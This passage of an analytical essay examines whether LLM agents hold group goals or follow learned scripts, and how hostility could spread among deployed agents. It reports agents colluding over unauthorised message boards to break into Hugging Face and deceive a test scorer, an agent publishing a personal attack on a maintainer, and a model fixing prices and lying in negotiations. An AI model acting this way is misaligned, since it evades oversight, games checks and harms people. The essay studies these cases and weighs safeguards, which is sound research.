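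The laboratory studies of groups provide little evidence about how agents respond to obstacles, because the agents could only choose from a few options. TomWikiAssist's behavior outside the laboratory provides more. When it couldn't deliver a complaint itself, it asked other editors to pass it on. This looks like a change of method in pursuit of a goal, but it could also be a later step in a learned script. People who get no answer to a complaint often take it to someone more senior or tell their story elsewhere, and a model can learn that sequence from their writing.

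A better test would make the expected next step pointless. In the invented case of the gardening society, a researcher could restore the deleted entry and tell the agent before it wrote its post. If the agent's only goal was to get the entry back, it would have no reason to accuse Marta. If it was continuing a script about an unfair moderator, it might still publish the accusation. The researcher could also offer a dull but reliable way to get the entry back, such as filling in a form, and see whether the agent used that instead of accusing Marta.

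Many of Chen's agents gave up points to disavow a cheater or leave a group that had betrayed them. This seems to be the best evidence that they had goals of their own, but it is limited. The points had no use outside the game, so giving them up doesn't show that the agents sacrificed anything they valued outside it. Even within the game, losing three of ten points is a loss to a model only if it is already trying to keep them. The agents' choices show only that they took disavowing or leaving seriously within the game.

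Chen also let agents spend a point to display their group's badge, which had no effect on any later choice. On gpt-5.4, 98% of agents paid for the badge in ordinary conditions and 48% did after a scandal in their group. On GPT-6 Astra, no agents paid for it in ordinary conditions, but 79% did after a member's success. People also wear a team's colours more readily after a win. One would expect a learned script that includes spending money to produce payments for a gesture like this.

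Leaving after a betrayal is more goal-like because it has the obvious purpose of getting the agent away from members who have targeted it. But advice to leave people who mistreat you is also common in human writing. If the perpetrators could follow the agent to its new group, leaving would no longer help, and an agent that still paid to leave would probably be following that advice rather than trying to escape.

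### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran security tests in which tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the messages, along with records from about 1,300 agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

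The agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm". They expressed excitement when they discovered other agents, made rules for working together and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Soffer and colleagues cite the incident as an example of a shared group identity with strong pressure to conform. Judged by the agents' language alone, it would be a striking case of group loyalty.

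The agents' actions fit a different main motive. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and their instructions warned that any other method would fail. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the break-in seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal answers.

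The agents tried several approaches to the same problem and moved hundreds of agents to whichever one looked promising. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped the break-in would also help with another approach, and seemed to lose interest when it found no sign that it would. OpenAI wasn't using the check the agents feared, so for days they had been working around an obstacle that didn't exist. They were acting on a false belief to reach an outcome, which is hard to explain as a fixed sequence of human behavior.

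The agents also used social scripts as a means to an end. Some recruited others that had little of their working budget left, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruiter told an agent that it had already lost its chance of a score, that its help could save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". People make the same kind of appeal when they remind someone of a promise, and here the agents used it to get information about how to pass the test. The sacrifices also seem smaller because some of the agents that made them had little left to lose.

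The score doesn't fully explain why agents joined the break-in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during its main period quickly joined. Wijk and colleagues report that agents realised the break-in was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the shared research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". An OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The inclination to help may therefore come from reward training and have little to do with human writing about loyalty.

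OpenAI set the tasks, so the agents didn't invent the aim of passing. But they pursued a passing score by methods their instructions prohibited, and in that sense the score had become a goal of their own. It is less clear whether they would pursue it in other situations. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, which suggests that the cooperation wasn't a single accident, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour.

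The investigation also had limits that affect claims about motives. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they mark, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that model, and the investigators found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The variety of methods the agents tried is therefore better evidence of a goal than summaries of what they thought.

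Marks and colleagues describe a simpler case of social behaviour used as a means to an end. In a simulation, someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The task gave it a reason to fix prices, though an observer who saw only its dealings with the other sellers might mistake them for loyalty within a trade. As with the scores at OpenAI, a person set the goal and the agent chose the methods.

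### How the cases divide

The table gives the explanation that best fits each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Best explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer sentences about "us" than "them" | Script | The bias changed with the training text, and the sentences had no outcome to serve |
| Favouring an arbitrary label | Script | The effect shrank when agents could keep the points, and it varied with the wording |
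| Copying how the group behaves | Habit of conforming | Favouritism reversed with the example, but conformity itself was steady on the stronger models |
| Paying to disavow a cheater | Probably a script | The payment changed nothing |
| Leaving after a betrayal | Undecided | Leaving is useful, but it is also familiar advice |
| Fairness towards humans | Undecided | A learned rule and ordinary information about the outsiders predict the same choices |
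| The article about Shambaugh | Undecided, closer to a script | It followed a familiar sequence, but the full log is missing |
| Warnings and complaints on Moltbook | Undecided | People may have told the agents what to post |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Goal | Agents changed methods repeatedly to get a passing score |

The article about Shambaugh is the hardest of these to classify. The agent's behaviour fits a learned script. It structured the article as a call-out post, focused more on his character than on getting the code accepted, and then apologised after other people objected, as is common in such disputes.

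But the agent had also written plans to press its complaint further. If it had carried them out and changed them when they failed, the case for a goal would be much stronger. The apology could also have served a goal, because an agent that wants other projects to accept its code has a reason to repair its reputation. The operator may also have prompted the apology.

A researcher with the full log and the same model could repeat the episode with small changes. In one version, a maintainer would accept the code when the agent was about to publish its article. In another, the agent would learn that a public accusation would end its chances with the project. If the agent published the article in both versions, a goal of getting the code accepted would be a poor explanation of its behavior. A learned script would be a poor explanation if the agent stopped in both versions and looked for another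 way to get its code accepted whenever someone rejected it.

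## How group hostility could escalate among deployed agents

Hostility between groups of agents could grow even if no agent has conflict as a goal. An agent that sees its own group treat outsiders badly may copy that behavior, giving the others another example to follow. Researchers have observed parts of this process in separate experiments. The evidence that the process could divide a whole population comes mostly from simulations of much simpler learners, and several findings suggest that hostility among real agents would often die out.

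### From one act to a group norm

Suppose that twenty agents now maintain the gardening society's seed catalogue and share a file of notes. Hostility towards the human moderators could spread in five steps:

1. Marta deletes an agent's entry. The agent accuses her in the forum, and the program saves the post in the shared notes.
2. The program includes the notes in the text that every other agent receives.
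3. A moderator deletes a second agent's entry. The notes contain an example of how agents respond to this, and the second agent takes it as the group's norm.
4. The second agent writes a similar accusation.
5. The notes now contain two examples, so a third agent sees a clearer pattern than the second did.

Chen's experiments support the later steps, because favouritism grew with the number of rounds and GPT-6 Astra copied other agents' choices much more than it repeated its own. They also suggest that the third step is weak at first. Chen concludes that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour, and that a single act changes only the reputation of whoever did it.

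Whether hostility spreads depends on R, the average number of further hostile acts that each one causes. If R stays below 1, a single act leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) acts in total, counting itself, which is 2 acts when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R stays above 1, the number of acts keeps growing until something limits it. R could also rise over time, because a longer record of hostile acts gives agents a stronger example to follow.

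Hostility can also pass through a memory that looks harmless. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions from 200 starting posts, running each one twice. The first agent to reply was told to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other, while the rest had the same neutral instructions in both. Some agents saw the full transcript, while others saw a running summary and the message they were replying to.

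A classifier scored the hostility of each text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a warning. Summaries of the hostile discussions fell below the threshold, but neutral agents that received them still wrote more hostile messages than neutral agents in the constructive version. An agent might read only that the discussion "has become heated". The message it was replying to may also have been hostile, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. The main model was gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old.

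### A simulation of trust between groups

Agents could also turn against outsiders without copying anyone, if bias distorts how they interpret outsiders' messages. In Caticha and colleagues' model, a biased listener adds an amount b to its agreement with a message from its own group and subtracts b from its agreement with one from the other group.

Suppose the listener's true agreement with a message is 0.3 and b is 0.5. The message counts as 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 if it comes from the in-group and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if it comes from the out-group. The listener treats the outsider's message as disagreement, so its trust in the outsider falls even though the two agree. An outsider can gain trust only when the listener's true agreement with the message is above 0.5.

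The model also gives the size of the change. Each listener has a distrust score for every other agent, with 0 as neutral. For a listener that starts at 0 with the uncertainty used in the simulations, one message changes the score by

[1 − 2Φ(h)] / √π

where h is the agreement after the shift and Φ(h) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below h. In the example, distrust falls by 0.33 if the speaker belongs to the in-group and rises by 0.09 if it doesn't. Without the bias, it would fall by 0.13 in both cases.

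Once a listener distrusts a speaker, it moves away from that speaker's views, so two agents that started out agreeing can end up as opponents. The outsider's first message leaves the listener's opinion unchanged, because the listener was still neutral towards the outsider when the message arrived. A second message from the outsider on the same question pushes their true agreement below 0.3, which makes it even harder for the outsider to gain trust.

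Caticha and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents with two arbitrary labels, random initial opinions and five yes-or-no questions to discuss. They varied the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it. Four kinds of population emerged:

| Bias | Whom agents trust | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak or rare | Agents who share their opinions | Two opposed camps, unrelated to the labels |
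| Common, towards their own group | Their own group | Two opposed camps that follow the labels |
| Strong, but many agents are unbiased | Mostly their own group | Two camps that don't follow the labels |
| Common, towards the other group | The other group | No consistent camps |

The first row shows that the population can split into camps that distrust each other even without group bias. Bias determines whether the split follows the labels. With b at 0.5 and every agent biased, the match between opinions and labels reached about 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. With b at 1 and half the agents biased, it was only 0.03, and it stayed there when the researchers ran the simulation 2,000 times longer. Trust still followed the labels in that population, so an audit of opinions alone would have missed the discrimination.

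These are simulations of simplified learners. Each agent is a list of 30 numbers for its opinions, a trust score for every other agent, and measures of its uncertainty about both. Agents can't write, publish or punish, so the worst they can do to an outsider is distrust it. The results also depend on the learning rule, since Caticha and colleagues report that a simpler rule doesn't produce discrimination.

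They compared their rule with the behaviour of one language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. To measure changes of opinion, they gave it six records from a fictional archive and then an analyst's conclusion, and counted how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's answer. To measure trust, they asked the model how likely another agent's judgment was to be sound, before and after that agent sent a new message. The direction of change usually matched the rule, and the correlations with the predicted changes were 0.90 for opinions and 0.85 for trust. These results are good support for the general rule in one model, but neither test included group labels, so the results don't show that a language model shifts its agreement by anything like b.

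### Populations of real models

In experiments, a whole population of language models can settle on a norm that nobody chose for it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the letter-matching game that Barrie and Törnberg later criticised. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and didn't know it belonged to a population, but groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

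Populations of agents often came to prefer a particular letter even when individual agents had no preference at the start. The model Llama 3.1, for example, chose between Q and M about equally often when it had no memory. Its bias appeared after two failed attempts to match a partner. After playing M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time, but after playing Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until the whole population used M.

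The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. In the most extreme cases, these agents needed to make up only 2% of the population to overturn an established choice in Llama 3, but 67% in Llama 2. The 2% figure, about one agent in a group of 48, was for a letter that the model only weakly favoured. Overturning a more strongly favoured letter took more agents.

The follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced the letters with socially sensitive words. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome became certain with very few agents for some pairs of words, but one pair needed about 10,000. A test with a handful of agents could therefore wrongly predict how a large deployment would behave. The agents only had to match each other's words,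 so the word they settled on doesn't show how they would treat the people it describes.

Agents in both studies earned points by matching each other, which gave them a reason to conform. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the reward. They showed an agent the opinions of all the others, asked which of two opinions it wanted to support, and repeated this with agents chosen at random. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted the formula

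P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + d))]

where m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, β is the strength of conformity and d is the model's own preference. Take β = 2 and d = 0.1 as an illustration. An agent facing an evenly divided population chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the others support the second, it chooses the first only 6% of the time. A population can therefore stay on the side that its members would individually reject.

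De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. Adding 35 of them to a population of 50 Gemma agents reversed the majority on a question about gender, and the new majority remained after they left. On renewable energy, the population returned to its original view even after 225 had been added. The model's own preference was stronger on that question, so conformity couldn't maintain the new majority.

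The set-up encouraged conformity, because agents saw only the list of opinions and had no memory of their own previous choice. The researchers also turned off or minimised extended reasoning in the models that offered it, and reasoning removed most of the conformity in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. Stating an opinion about energy is also very different from attacking another group.

The closest evidence from a public platform comes from Chirper.ai, a social network for agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents tended to follow others who already resembled them, and the similarity between connected agents, including those with no written character, grew about sixfold over a year. About 31% of agents posted something toxic at least once, and toxic agents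 tended to be connected to one another. These patterns are consistent with agents influencing each other, but similar agents could also have reacted to the same topics.

### Why hostility may die out

Agents don't necessarily blame a whole group for what one member does. In Chen's scandal experiments, they punished the cheater but not the rest of the group. Attacks by another group had no consistent effect on how much agents favoured their own. After five rounds of persecution, this favouritism rose by 2.4 points on gpt-4o and fell by 2.0 points on gpt-5.1. If hostility escalated mainly through retaliation, favouritism should have risen on most models.

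Interaction on public platforms has also been shallow. Most comments on Moltbook received no reply, and a hostile post that nobody answers gives other agents little to copy. But agents with a shared task can interact much more intensively, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

A model's own preferences may also limit hostility. If developers have trained a model firmly against abuse, its agents may return to civil behaviour after a hostile minority leaves. De Marzo's agents returned to their earlier position on renewable energy after a minority left, but this is only an analogy because the experiment didn't test abuse. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), agents took a hostile stance 98–100% of the time in three cascades of hateful posts and never in a harmless one. The simulation was designed to reproduce how human users behave, so the result shows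 more about what agents will do in character than about how they behave by default.

The spread of emotion can also stop partway. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that alarm moved through a simulated crowd and then levelled off, with some agents still alarmed. A calm minority reduced the panic modestly but didn't prevent it, and with one model, the alarm didn't keep spreading.

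It is unclear whether more capable models would be safer. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), heavy incivility more than doubled the length of debates between agents running the smallest of three models, and the larger models were less affected. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow majorities more closely. A more capable model might therefore cope better with one rude opponent but adopt a hostile norm more readily once most of its group has adopted it.

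### Safeguards

A safeguard can prevent the first hostile act, keep other agents from seeing it, or make them less likely to copy it. The table lists the main options.

| Safeguard | What it should do | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair early rounds | Give agents an even-handed example | Tested in point-sharing games | Someone has to arrange the first interactions |
| No needless team labels | Stop agents extending a grudge to strangers | Tested in point-sharing games | Agents sometimes need to know who works for whom |
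| Records of individual conduct | Let agents judge members separately | Tested, worked on stronger models | Privacy, and lasting harm from false entries |
| Cleaning shared memory | Keep hostility out of other agents' context | Tested in simulated discussions | May delete legitimate complaints |
| A reminder to consider harm | Prevent the first hostile act | Early evidence | A slightly longer prompt |
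| Human approval of posts about a person | Stop an attack before publication | Proposed only | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Tests of whole populations | Find problems before release | Used in research, only proposed as routine practice | Many runs at several sizes |

Fair early rounds look worthwhile, because agents showed little favouritism after an even-handed prepared history. Chen also advises measuring how a population behaves in its first rounds, since that determines whether it takes sides. No one has tested how long a fair start lasts once hostile agents join. De Marzo's results suggest that a determined minority could sometimes undo it, since in some cases fewer than one stubborn agent per ten ordinary ones was enough.

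Removing group labels and keeping individual records work better together. In Chen's experiment, gpt-4.1 favoured a stingy member of its own group over a generous outsider by 0.5 points when labels were visible, but favoured the outsider by 1.6 points when they were hidden. Removing labels won't prevent every division, since Caticha's simulated agents formed opposing camps without any group bias. Hiding that the other side is human could also harm people, because agents in one experiment stopped favouring their own side when they learned this.

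Keeping records on individuals is also risky, because a file on each person's conduct can be used to shame them publicly. MJ Rathbun planned to keep such a record of its disputes with maintainers. A safer system would store verifiable events, such as "deleted entry 14 as a duplicate", and leave out agents' opinions of the person's motives.

For shared memory, Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that removing hostile content before the program wrote its summary greatly reduced the hidden effect, while cleaning the finished summary could miss it. The combination that worked best also cleaned the transcript and retrained the model to prefer civil replies. Wang and colleagues designed another filter for their experiment with supposed humans. It looks for unverified claims about who is human and rewrites them as uncertain or keeps them out of later prompts.

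Shortening each agent's memory would probably not be enough. De Marzo's agents remembered nothing between choices, yet a reversed majority could persist because every agent saw what the others currently supported. A platform would also have to limit what it shows to everyone, for example by keeping a disputed accusation out of the shared feed until someone has checked it.

Hashemi and Macy propose a prompt that reminds agents to consider the harm a post could do, and estimate that it could reduce harmful activity by 42%. The prompt is easy to add, so it is worth trying, but an agent can easily ignore a reminder, as MJ Rathbun did with the instruction in its character file not to be an asshole.

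Requiring a human to approve posts is the most direct protection for someone in Shambaugh's position, but it would be impractical for every post on a site as fast as Moltbook. A narrower rule could require approval only for posts that name a real person and accuse them of something. Reviewers may still approve posts without reading them, and an operator who wants a fight will approve the attack. But the rule would make it much harder for operators to claim they didn't know what their agents were posting.

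Agents that behave well alone can still behave badly together, so developers also need to test whole populations. Caticha and colleagues propose a simple measure of discrimination. For each pair of agents, the tester averages their trust in each other, on a scale from −1 to 1, and reverses the sign if they belong to different groups. The average over all pairs is close to 1 when agents trust their own group and distrust other groups. A developer could calculate this for language models by asking agents to rate one another, though what agents say about their group doesn't always match what they do.

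The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of agents. The group-size study reduced it by recording a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then simulating thousands of agents from the stored values. This was feasible because two words and five remembered interactions allow only 1,365 possible memories. Agents that write freely have far too many possible histories for this shortcut, so developers would have to run the models directly.

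### Who is responsible when nobody is watching

An operator who barely supervises an agent is still responsible for what it publishes. The operator gives the agent its accounts and tools, decides whether it needs approval, and can switch it off. MJ Rathbun's operator may not have intended an attack, but they were unaware of it because of how they had chosen to run the agent.

Other parties share responsibility for what they control. The developer decides how readily the model will write a personal attack. The makers of agent software choose the default character file and whether publishing requires approval. A company that both develops the model and runs the agents, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, is responsible for both roles.

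Responsibility for escalation across many agents is harder to assign. If twenty people each run one mildly biased agent, each person may see nothing alarming in their own logs. The platform can see all the posts and decides which ones enter other agents' context, so it is best placed to notice and interrupt a growing pattern, and it should have a duty to do so. Operators would still be responsible for their own agents' posts, so the platform would need to know who they are.
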